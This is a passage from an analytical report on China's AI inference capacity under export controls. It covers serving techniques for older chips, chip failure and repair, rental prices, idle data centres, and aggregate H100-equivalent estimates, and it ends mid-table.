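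*HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Four A100s did the prefill and four p150a boards from the chipmaker Tenstorrent did the decode. The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the p150a in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode. Within the same limits on waiting time, the mixed system produced 0.5% less output than eight A100s for chat and 8% less for summarising documents.

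The mixed system therefore improves cost and power efficiency rather than throughput. It produced up to 2.03 times as many tokens per dollar, assuming prices of $1,400 for a p150a and $7,000 for the 80-gigabyte A100 it replaced. It also produced up to 1.26 times as many tokens per watt. For a country short of good chips, it is more useful that the cheap boards freed half of the A100s for other work with little loss of output.

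This depended on sending the cache directly from one chip's memory to the other's. When Park and colleagues copied it through the host computers' memory instead, the mixed system missed its waiting-time targets even at the lowest request rate they tried. They had to modify Tenstorrent's drivers to build the direct route, and they knew of no other maker of non-GPU accelerators whose software was open enough to allow it. A company that wanted to link H20s to Ascends this way might need Huawei's help.

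The size of the cache matters too. Llama 3.1 70B produces about 2.5 gigabytes of cache for an 8,000-token input, while V4-Flash produces about 30 megabytes, which even a slow network can carry.

In theory, China has enough other chips to handle prefill for all its H20s. The H800s it bought legally could do this for fewer than a third of them, and by the same calculation the rest would need roughly 340,000 to 500,000 of the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts. Those Ascends would then not be available for decode, and many belong to different companies from the H20s, so a full pairing is unlikely. The gain would be large only for services that promise fast replies.

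### Pooling lightly used models

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegaeon* that 94% of the 779 models in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

Memory limits how many models can share a chip. The marketplace's models average 25 gigabytes, so only two or three fit on an 80-gigabyte chip. An operator can keep the others in the host computer's memory and load them when a request arrives, but earlier systems switched models only after finishing a whole reply. If requests arrive at random, the share of models that are busy at any moment is:

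share of models busy = 1 − e^(−request rate × time per request)

At 0.037 requests per second for each model and 16.8 seconds per request, each model is in use about 46% of the time. A hundred such models would tie up about 46 chips, even though they receive only 3.7 requests per second in total. One or a few chips could handle that many requests if they were all for the same model.

Alibaba's Aegaeon system lets a chip switch models partway through a reply. The chip generates some tokens for one model, moves the KV cache to host memory, loads another model and later returns to the first. Because it generates tokens faster than the user needs them, there are still tokens left to show during the pause. An unoptimised switch can take tens of seconds, but Alibaba cut this to less than one second, partly by loading the next model in advance. In tests, ten decode chips served 70 models.

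In Alibaba's marketplace, Aegaeon reduced the number of H20s serving 47 models from 1,192 to 213 (82%). The average share of time the GPUs were busy rose from 13–34% to 48%. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that the core techniques are in production in the marketplace.

Alibaba's old arrangement, however, used enough chips for about eleven copies of each model, while one copy of each would have needed only 104 chips. Alibaba keeps spare chips for breakdowns and peaks in demand, and pooling lets many models share them.

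The 82% saving does not apply to popular models, which already keep their chips busy. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 14.5% of the fleet (82% of 17.7%). Pooling might save a little more by absorbing bursts of demand for popular models, but it works poorly when users expect very fast replies. With limits of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a system that permanently kept up to two models on each chip.

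### Storing parameters in 4 bits

Storing parameters in four bits speeds up memory reads even on a chip without FP4 circuits, though it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. V4-Flash takes up about 150 GB in four bits and would take up about 284 GB in eight. For 256 users and decode only, the corrected formulas estimate that the four-bit version raises output over the eight-bit one by 73% on a server with eight A100s, 65% with eight H20s and 52% with eight B300s. Older chips gain more here because they spend more of their time reading parameters.

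Four-bit storage can also make an otherwise unusable old server usable. In a large batch, an A100 server could give each user at most 16 tokens per second with the eight-bit version and 28 with the four-bit version. DeepSeek-R1 needs two A100 servers at eight bits but only one at four bits.

The gain disappears when arithmetic speed is the limit, for example when each server handles whole requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Rounding an existing model to four bits can also make its answers worse. V4-Flash is less at risk because DeepSeek itself supplies most of the parameters in FP4.

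### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model or an extra layer guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one step. It keeps the guesses that come before the first mistake. Checking several tokens requires more arithmetic than generating one, but the chip reads the parameters only once, so the step takes barely longer when memory bandwidth is the limit.

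If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right and the system makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens from each step is:

tokens per step = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If each guessed token has a 70% chance of being correct, the rate assumed in Huawei's 910C tests, one guess per step produces an average of 1.7 tokens per step, and three guesses produce about 2.5. The real rate depends on the text, since predictable code is easier to guess than unusual prose.

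Wrong guesses still use arithmetic, so with one guess per step the chip does twice the arithmetic to produce 1.7 times as many tokens. An H20 server decoding V4-Flash for 256 users has enough idle arithmetic units to do the extra work, and its output would rise from 11,900 to about 20,200 tokens per second, ignoring the work of making the guesses. With 4,000 users, its arithmetic units are already fully used, and its output would fall by about 12%. A B300 server with 4,000 users would still gain the full 70%.

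Speculative decoding therefore helps most on chips that can do a lot of arithmetic for each byte of bandwidth. These include the B300 and the H800, but not the H20. The H20 gains even less on R1, which needs far more arithmetic for attention.

### Reusing cached input

An AI agent resends its whole history at each step, and many chatbot requests begin with the same instructions. If an operator keeps the KV cache for that text, the chip can load it instead of repeating the prefill. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that spread these caches across the accelerator's memory, the host computer's memory and storage drives.

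The next table applies DeepSeek's two published cache rates, 56% on its H800s and 97% on Huawei's 950DTs, to V4-Flash requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It uses the corrected formulas and allows 50 milliseconds between tokens.

| Input found in the cache | 8 × A100 | 8 × H800 | 8 × H20 | 8 × B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 tokens/s | 35,500 tokens/s | 5,300 tokens/s | 81,000 tokens/s |
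| 56% | 11,100 tokens/s | 71,000 tokens/s | 10,600 tokens/s | 161,000 tokens/s |
| 97% | 39,000 tokens/s | 124,000 tokens/s | 39,000 tokens/s | 420,000 tokens/s |

At the lower rate, every server's output doubles. At the higher rate, output rises to about 7 times its original level on the A100 and H20 servers, 5 times on the B300 server and 3.5 times on the H800 server. Prefill is the A100's and H20's main weakness in this job, and caching removes nearly all of it. The B300's lead over the H20 falls from 15 times to 11 times.

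Chen and colleagues cite a much larger throughput gain, 525%, for Mooncake, a serving system that keeps caches in the host computers' spare memory and storage. Mooncake also separates prefill from decode, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of caching alone.

Caching doesn't help with new text, and the stored text must exactly match the start of the new request. The cache must also reach the right chip quickly. This is easy with V4-Flash's small cache, but the cache for 8,000 tokens on Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B is about 4 gigabytes, which takes a noticeable time to load from a storage drive.

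### Redesigning the model for scarce memory

Shrinking the cache itself can make a much larger difference. *HySparse2* (2026) lists four ways to do this. A model can share or compress the entries of its attention heads (the parallel comparisons that each layer makes between tokens), merge neighbouring tokens, share entries between layers, or store each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek has used all four.

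| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Main way of saving memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | Shares entries between attention heads |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | Compresses the heads' entries |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.5 KB | 0.35 GB | Merges neighbouring tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | Shares entries between layers and uses FP4 |

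The two newest figures come from NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*.

V4 has two main kinds of attention layer. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and then uses sparse attention, which reads only the entries that look relevant to the next token. The other merges every 128 tokens. NVIDIA says that together they cut the arithmetic per token by 73% and the cache by 90% compared with DeepSeek-V3.2. V4-Pro can save that much arithmetic only with long contexts, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion.

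The first kind of layer reads the cache so selectively that most of it can stay outside the accelerator. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) calculates that 32 requests of 64,000 tokens need 0.5 GB on the chip and 14.1 GB in the host's memory. This helps chips with little memory, although fetching entries from the host takes time. The paper's system was 21% to 43% faster than three earlier ones at that load, but those systems also kept caches in host memory. The result doesn't show how the system compares with a chip that has enough HBM to hold the whole cache.

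V4.1-Flash also reduces prefill computation. Its 40 layers are split into two halves, and the second half builds its long-range cache from the output of the first. Most input tokens therefore pass through only 20 layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic for long inputs, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. iXBT's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash получила 552 млрд параметров и контекст до 1 млн токенов* (2026) reports that extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic for each output token by only a quarter.

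DeepSeek saves even more space on caches kept between requests by recomputing the intermediate results for a short stretch of text instead of storing them all. DeepSeek (2026) says V4.1-Flash's caches need a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the storage that the previous generation's did.

The model's large lookup table can also go in the host's memory, because each token needs only a few dozen of its entries. TecnoAndroid estimates that this cuts the accelerator memory needed in FP8 from 763 GB to about 567 GB. The full model would leave almost no memory free on an H20 server with 768 GB. Moving the table to the host would leave about 200 GB for caches, enough for some 2,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

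An operator can't add most of these features to an existing model. Sparse attention alone usually doesn't shrink the stored cache, according to *KARA* (2026). Merging tokens typically has to be part of the model's original training. A country with old chips therefore depends on developers, such as DeepSeek, that design for scarce memory and release their models.

New model designs also need new software. V4's layers keep caches of different sizes and discard old entries by different rules, which the standard method of managing cache memory can't handle. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a custom memory layout and matching attention kernels. Each kind of chip needs its own version of these kernels, and DeepSeek's published serving software covers only the newest chips.

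### Which gains favour older chips

Owners of new chips can use nearly all of these methods too, so they raise a country's absolute capacity more than its position relative to others. Xiang and colleagues say pooling works better on high-end GPUs, because a faster chip wastes more when idle. V4's smaller caches have not closed the gap either. NVIDIA says its GB200 rack gets 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 on V4-Pro when both serve users at similar speeds.

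Of these methods, cache reuse does the most to help the A100 and H20 catch up, provided that most of the input is repeated. Splitting the stages helps owners of mixed stocks because they can give H20s and similar chips the work those chips do best. Smaller caches help chips with little memory. The eight-H100 server that could hold only 15 long agent sessions on Kimi K2.6 would have room for more than 1,500 of the same length on a four-bit V4.1-Flash with the lookup table in host memory. Arithmetic or bandwidth would limit the server long before its memory filled up.

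Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total. Speculative decoding and chunked prefill, for example, both use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode, and the chip can use that idle time only once. Measured results may also already include some of the gains. DeepSeek's H800 figures and Ant Group's H20 figures both reflect split stages, and DeepSeek's also reflect cache reuse. An estimate based on those figures should add only the gains from later changes, such as a higher cache hit rate or a model that needs less memory.

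## From chips bought to chips working: failure, repair, power and idle capacity

Published counts of China's chips add up sales and subtract almost nothing for chips that no longer work. Epoch AI acknowledges that owners may already have retired some chips from 2022, but it leaves failures and retirements out of its sales data for simplicity. This omission hardly matters for chips delivered last year, but the oldest A100s are more than six years old. Even new chips produce nothing until they are installed in a building with power and have customers to serve.

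### Faults that need a restart and chips that die

Data-centre GPUs often produce errors but rarely fail permanently. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four chips, all of which had stopped booting. The H100s logged 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two chips because of memory faults.

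A critical error often ends the job running on the chip, and clearing the error can require a reset or a reboot. One fault in an A100's control processor kept a server out of use for 23 hours. Even so, the A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time and the H100 servers 99.3%. That is nine or ten minutes of downtime a day, which is small enough to leave out of an estimate of inference capacity.

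Logs from large training runs suggest higher failure rates, but they count interruptions rather than replacements. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Morphlux* (2025) attributes 30% of the failures in that run to faulty GPUs, which would be about 126. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of those interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused another 7.4%.

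The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming eight GPUs per server in the most recent job.

| Cluster | Event counted | Events per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Chip replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100s | Chip replaced | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 training, H100s | Interruption from a faulty GPU | about 5% |
| Job on about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption from GPU memory or computation | about 3% |

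Many of the interruptions did not kill a chip. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. These rates differ so much that nobody can reliably estimate the number of dead chips from a log of interruptions.

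The Delta rates are uncertain because they are based on only six replacements. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% range is 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. The rates also come from a well-run academic data centre where the A100s were busy only 51% of the time.

Delta's H100s are a better guide to the H20's reliability than its A100s, because the H100s and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and have 96 gigabytes of memory. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s, which had 40 gigabytes. When a row of memory fails, the chip substitutes a spare one, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100.

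### How many A100s are left

If a stock loses the same share of its chips every year, the share still working is:

share still working = (1 − annual loss)^(years since purchase)

The next table applies this to December 2026. Chip ages are counted from the middle of each buying period, which ran from the first shipments in mid-2020 to the ban in October 2022.

| Bought in | Average age, years | 3% annual loss | 6% annual loss | 9% annual loss |
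|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.2 | 83% | 68% | 56% |
| 2021 | 5.4 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| 2022 | 4.5 | 87% | 76% | 65% |

China legally bought about 198,000 A100s. Their split by year is unknown. If they are 5.4 years old on average, about 168,000 would remain at a 3% annual loss, 142,000 at 6% and 119,000 at 9%. At Delta's replacement rate, about 194,000 would remain.

A loss of 3% to 6% seems most plausible for chips whose owners can get them repaired. That range includes the rates from both training logs and is well above Delta's rate, to allow for harder use. The 9% case would fit chips run around the clock for years with little maintenance. A constant rate may also understate losses among the oldest chips, since failures could become more common with age.

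Epoch AI assumes that chips last three to six years, a range that gives very different estimates of how many still work. If every chip lasted exactly three years, no legally bought A100 would have survived past October 2025. If every chip lasted six, only the 2020 purchases would be gone. The three-year figure can't be right for China, because owners there were still renting out A100s in October 2026. Typical lifespans also reflect owners replacing working chips with better ones, which is much harder under an export ban.

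Failed chips also limit what the working chips in the same server can run. If chips fail at random and 6% are lost each year, only 7% of eight-chip servers still have all their original chips after 5.4 years. A server with six working A100s can run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a four-bit DeepSeek-R1 would leave little memory for users' text. Owners can get around this by combining working chips from several servers into fewer complete ones.

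For the national total, losses among H20s matter far more than losses among A100s. The H20s are about two years old on average. Of the 1.49 million sold, about 1.40 million would still work at a 3% annual loss, 1.30 million at 6% and 1.22 million at 9%. At 6%, China would have lost about 190,000 H20s, nearly as many as the A100s it bought legally.

### Repair without Nvidia's help

Chinese owners can't send failed restricted chips back to Nvidia for repair. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, found around a dozen small companies repairing them instead. They mostly repair smuggled H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One company in Shenzhen could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

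If the remaining firms were all about as large as the smaller one, repair firms together could fix roughly 32,000 chips a year. If 6% of all the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally broke each year, that would be about 26,000 chips. The firms could therefore have kept up with these chips in mid-2025 if they had no other work, but the same rate among H20s would add about 90,000 broken chips a year.

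Repairs are cheap compared with replacement. The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. By September 2026, sellers were asking 134,000 yuan for an 80-gigabyte A100, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. At that autumn's rental rates, renting out a repaired chip would recover the repair cost in two to four months.

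Spare parts are the harder problem. The firms replace broken parts but did not tell Reuters where they get the replacements. Boards beyond repair are an obvious source, since one with a failed processor may still have working power circuits or connectors. If parts from every two failed boards could repair one of them, a 6% annual failure rate would become a 3% annual loss. But failed memory is harder to replace this way because it sits in the same package as the processor, and memory is now the leading cause of interruptions in the job on 32,000 GPUs.

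A repaired chip may be less reliable than one that never failed. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that in a cluster of thousands of GPUs, machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The cluster's operators keep such machines out of large training runs. The machines would still be useful for inference, where a failure stops one server or a small group instead of the whole job.

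Losing the maker's support matters less than it might seem, because Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years and even the last A100s sold before the ban would have been out of warranty by late 2025. But an owner without any repair service would lose hardware quickly. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of those failures required vendor repair. At that rate, between a fifth and almost half of the hardware would fail within a year.

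### When a working chip is not worth running

A chip can work perfectly well and still cost more to run than it earns. An owner should keep a server as long as:

value of its tokens, or its rent > electricity + space and upkeep

The price the owner paid for a server doesn't matter when deciding whether to keep it running, because switching it off won't recover the money. If the building has no spare power, the server must also earn more than whatever else could use the same power.

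Nvidia rates its own eight-A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts. If cooling adds 30% and electricity costs 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running the server at full power for a month takes about 6,200 kilowatt-hours and costs about 4,300 yuan. In October 2026, a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s rented for an average of 39,000 yuan a month in the Yangtze River Delta, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. That is about nine times the electricity bill, so the server would be worth running even if space and upkeep cost several times as much as the power.

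The same test works with tokens. By the earlier calculation, an A100 server running V4-Flash produces 5,600 output tokens per second, or about 15 billion a month if it runs continuously. At that rate, electricity costs about 0.3 yuan per million output tokens, including the electricity used to process the input. At the October rent, a customer who kept the server fully busy would pay about 2.7 yuan per million output tokens.

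A100s with 40 gigabytes are much closer to the limit. Shanghai Metals Market's *Monthly rental of Atlas 300V full system in South China* gives a range of 7,000 to 10,000 yuan a month for servers with these chips. After electricity, that leaves 2,700 to 5,700 yuan for space, staff and repairs. A modest fall in rents could lead owners to retire these servers while the 80-gigabyte ones remained very profitable.

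Even where power is limited, owners in China have only a moderate reason to replace their A100s. An H100 server, which Nvidia rates at up to 10.2 kilowatts, earns about a third more rent per kilowatt than an A100 server, but H100s are hard to get. Huawei's chips save less power than H100s do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the arithmetic capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 2.6 for an A100 server.

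### What 2026 rents show

The table lists rents that Shanghai Metals Market reported for complete servers in September 2026. The H800 figure is from its *A100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 40,000*, and the others are from its review of the week to 24 September.

| Server | Monthly rent, yuan | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 98,000–125,000 | 119–152% |
| H100 | 82,500 | 100% |
| H800 (annual contract) | 69,000 | 84% |
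| Ascend 910C | 65,000 | 79% |
| A100, 80 GB | 37,500 | 45% |
| Ascend 910B | 20,000 | 24% |

The A100's 45% falls between its shares of the H100's arithmetic rate (32%) and bandwidth (61%). The 910B and the A100 have similar specifications, but a 910B server rents for only about half as much as an A100 server, apparently because customers pay a lot for Nvidia's software.

Sale prices rose even faster than rents. A server with A100s cost up to 600,000 yuan in June 2026, three times as much as in late 2025, according to a Financial Times story cited in Telepolis' *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*. By September, sellers were asking 1.15 to 1.35 million yuan, though the June and September prices may be for different configurations. At 1.25 million yuan, a buyer would take three years to recover the price at October's rents, after paying for electricity. Anyone who pays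 that much for a server already four to six years old must expect it to keep running until about 2029, or rents to rise further.

AI chips became scarce in China after Washington tightened its controls on smuggling and Chinese customs reportedly held up even chips with export approval. Buyers were left competing for whatever was already in the country. In December, resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers had sold out and buyers were settling for H200s, H100s or even A100s (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, while US rents had fallen by about 7% since October.

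Old chips have kept their value outside China too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in October that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, and that even A100s cost more than in January. Sarı (2026) tracked posted prices at 75 cloud providers. The median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 per hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, but providers were still renting them out.

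These are mostly asking prices, and Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* warns that actual transaction prices in China are opaque. We also can't tell from them how many A100s still work. In October, Shanghai Metals Market found a dealer with only one A100 server in stock, which could have been due to strong demand or a shortage of working chips. But at these prices, it is very unlikely that many owners have switched off 80-gigabyte A100s to save electricity.

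### Unfinished buildings and idle chips

In 2025, news reports described many newly built Chinese AI data centres as largely unused, even though China was short of the best Nvidia chips. Idle capacity remained a problem in November 2026, when Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* describes mismatches between chip models, regions and times of day.

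Small clusters are worth less per chip than large ones because large models and large customers need many identical servers. In September 2026, a single 910B server rented for 15,000 yuan a month, a quarter less than each server in a bulk order. A data centre with a few dozen servers of several kinds may therefore struggle to find customers even when chips are scarce.

Location should matter less for inference than for other work. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre, a delay that a chatbot user would not notice. Remote data centres could therefore handle more inference if they have good network links and suitable chips.

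Some developers also build before they have customers. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* describes a planned 6.2 billion yuan centre in Fujian province that was still seeking commercial partners in November 2026. Another company in the province had built a cluster of H800s and signed a services contract worth 759 million yuan, but the contract ended early. In *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Bajarin (2026) expects China to keep adding capacity before the business case looks attractive, because it wants its AI industry to survive without foreign suppliers.

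Plans like these can also inflate a chip count. A project in Gansu province specifies about 3,072 Nvidia processors, but its tender documents don't show that they have been delivered. A building can also be nearly finished long before it operates. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, satellite images showed one building complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026. For a later building with room for 100,000 chips, Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks will be occupied. An analyst should subtract empty racks from a count based on floor space, but not from one based on chip sales.

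The shortage of 2026 has increased the use of good chips more than that of weak ones. Moonshot AI came close to its server limit after releasing Kimi K3 and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity, and renters took the cheapest A100 servers first. But one data centre in South China was still looking for tenants for servers with eight of Huawei's 24-gigabyte Atlas cards, which it offered for only 2,500 yuan a month.

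A chip with an owner and a customer is still idle for part of the day. If DeepSeek had reserved enough H800 servers for the busiest part of the day for which it published figures, 18% of them would have been idle on average. On Delta, the H100s were busy 41% of the time, while some of Alibaba's chips for rarely used models were busy 13% of the time before the company pooled them. Because these measurements vary so much, a national estimate could reasonably assume that chips are busy anywhere from 20% to 55% of the time. It should not apply the full discount for idle time to DeepSeek's average output per server, which already includes some slack periods.

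### Russia's A100 supercomputers

Russia has a much smaller stock of chips, which has also had little legal resupply. The Top500 list of November 2021 included three A100 machines owned by the internet company Yandex and one owned by Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Their combined speed on the list's benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, was about 62 PFLOPS. An A100 typically reaches 12 to 15 TFLOPS on that benchmark, so the four machines had roughly 4,600 A100s. The United States and its allies cut off legal sales a few months after the list came out, following Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

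After five years, about 3,900 of the chips would remain at a 3% annual loss, 3,400 at 6% and 2,900 at 9%. The 3,400 chips left at 6% would fill about 420 servers, which could run V4-Flash for nearly 120,000 users at once at 20 tokens per second each. That would be a useful national service, but only about a fortieth of what China's surviving A100s could provide at the same rate of loss.

The Top500 list can't show whether the Russian chips still work, because owners don't have to repeat the test every year. The slowest of the four Russian machines scored about 12 PFLOPS in 2021, and a machine needed 2.857 PFLOPS to qualify in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The slowest machine would still qualify on its 2021 score, however many of its chips had failed since.

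## A full estimate for China, and checks against it

ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI chips with the arithmetic capacity of about 2.8 million H100s. About 1.8 million of that was inside China. The table gives ChinaTalk's medians and 90% ranges, except for the range in the "All chips in China" row, which was calculated by assuming that errors in the three counts above it are unrelated.

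| Chips | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| *All chips in China* | 1.8 million | about 1.4–2.8 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| *Total* | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

OpenAI alone was using almost as much computing power as China's entire domestic stock of AI chips provides. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 81,000 H100e, so China's domestic stock would fill about 22 such sites.

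The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before each ban come to about 440,000 H100e, a quarter of the stock in China. The pre-restriction stock rises to about 1 million H100e, more than half of the total, if it also includes Huawei Ascends made with foreign memory that arrived before the HBM restriction of December 2024. The Ascends come to about 700,000 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that about 150,000 of that contains smuggled memory, which leaves about 550,000 with memory from before the restriction.

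The number of rented chips is the hardest to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is what cloud companies worldwide could have rented to anyone after the leading American AI developers took their share, so it is a ceiling on supply. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

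Individual contracts are small compared with these totals. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 37,000 H100e, so it would take 27 deals that size to reach ChinaTalk's median.

### Why the ranges can't simply be added

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). That is too wide for a 90% range unless the four counts tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all four counts exceed their high ends is 1 in 160,000.

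A Monte Carlo simulation handles this better, because it rarely draws extreme values for all four counts at once. If the errors in ChinaTalk's four ranges are unrelated, the total should have a 90% range of roughly 2.3 to 4.1 million.

Medians don't add up exactly either. The smuggled amount could be far above its median of 452,000 H100e but not far below it, because it can't be less than zero. The average of the possible values is therefore higher, at around 580,000 H100e. Averages of separate counts can be added, but the median of a total has to be calculated from the combined distribution. That median is about 2.9 million H100e here, so adding the separate medians causes only a small error.

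Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows a larger effect. The estimate based on evidence of chips leaving suppliers had a median of 530,000 H100e, and the one based on evidence of chips on sale in China had a median of 700,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower estimate, yet the combined median was 660,000, above the midpoint. The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, was also narrower relative to its median than either original range.

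The simulation must also account for correlated errors. Epoch AI divided 2025 into three periods to estimate resales. If it had drawn a separate random value for each period, high and low draws would have partly cancelled out, making the estimate for the year look more certain than it was. Epoch AI therefore added a random factor that raised or lowered the estimates for all three periods together.

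Errors can also offset each other. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. If they are in another overseas data centre serving Chinese customers, they should be counted as rented instead, which would lower the count of smuggled chips and raise the count of rented ones.

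The range of 2.3 to 4.1 million therefore seems more reasonable than the published one, if each of the four ranges is sound. ChinaTalk is more cautious and is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

### Bringing the estimate up to the end of 2026

Chinese factories added more to the stock in 2026 than smugglers or legal importers did. The next table starts from the medians above and adds a central estimate for each change during the year.

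| Item | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China, end of 2025 | 1.82 million | ChinaTalk's medians |
| Huawei's output | +820,000 | Between Epoch AI's 880,000 and 750,000 |
| Other Chinese makers' output | +130,000 | Twice their shipments in the first half |
| Smuggled chips | +310,000 | ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, repeated |
| Imported H200s | +30,000 | Reported arrivals |
| Failures | −80,000 | 3–6% of the earlier stock |
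| *Chips in China, end of 2026* | about 3.0 million | |

The lower Huawei figure leaves out the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that need Chinese HBM, whose supply is doubtful. Some chips that Huawei finishes late in the year will not be running until 2027.

Smuggling is the least certain addition. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow. If no smuggled chips had arrived in 2026, the total would be 2.7 million. The table leaves out most of the unidentified Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in the first half of the year. Allowing for the uncertainty about smuggling, this omission and the uncertainty in the starting figure, a reasonable range for the total is about 2.5 to 4 million.

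Rented chips add roughly a million H100e for now, bringing the total to about 4 million. Chinese companies could lose much of this rented capacity under the US rule of November 2026, which requires existing operations above its threshold to have authorisation by mid-February 2027. Tencent's contract in Japan is nearly 50 times the threshold. Many Southeast Asian contracts run for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but their length doesn't exempt them. If US officials refused every application and all the large rentals ended, Chinese companies would lose about a quarter of the chips they can use.

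### From H100-equivalents to tokens per second

DeepSeek-R1 is a good model for converting the stock into tokens, because engineers have published results for it on the H20, H800, H100 and Ascend 910C. The calculation below assumes requests with 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with each user receiving about 20 tokens per second. Each request takes up one chip for:

seconds per request = 4,000 ÷ prefill rate + 1,000 ÷ decode rate

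An H20 processes 2,060 input tokens per second or generates 675 output tokens per second. A request therefore takes 3.4 seconds of chip time, so the chip averages about 290 output tokens per second. The table applies the same method to all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 except a few from AMD.

| Chips | Number | Output tokens/s, each | Total, million tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 290 | 440 |
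| H800 | 116,000 | 650–1,060 | 75–125 |
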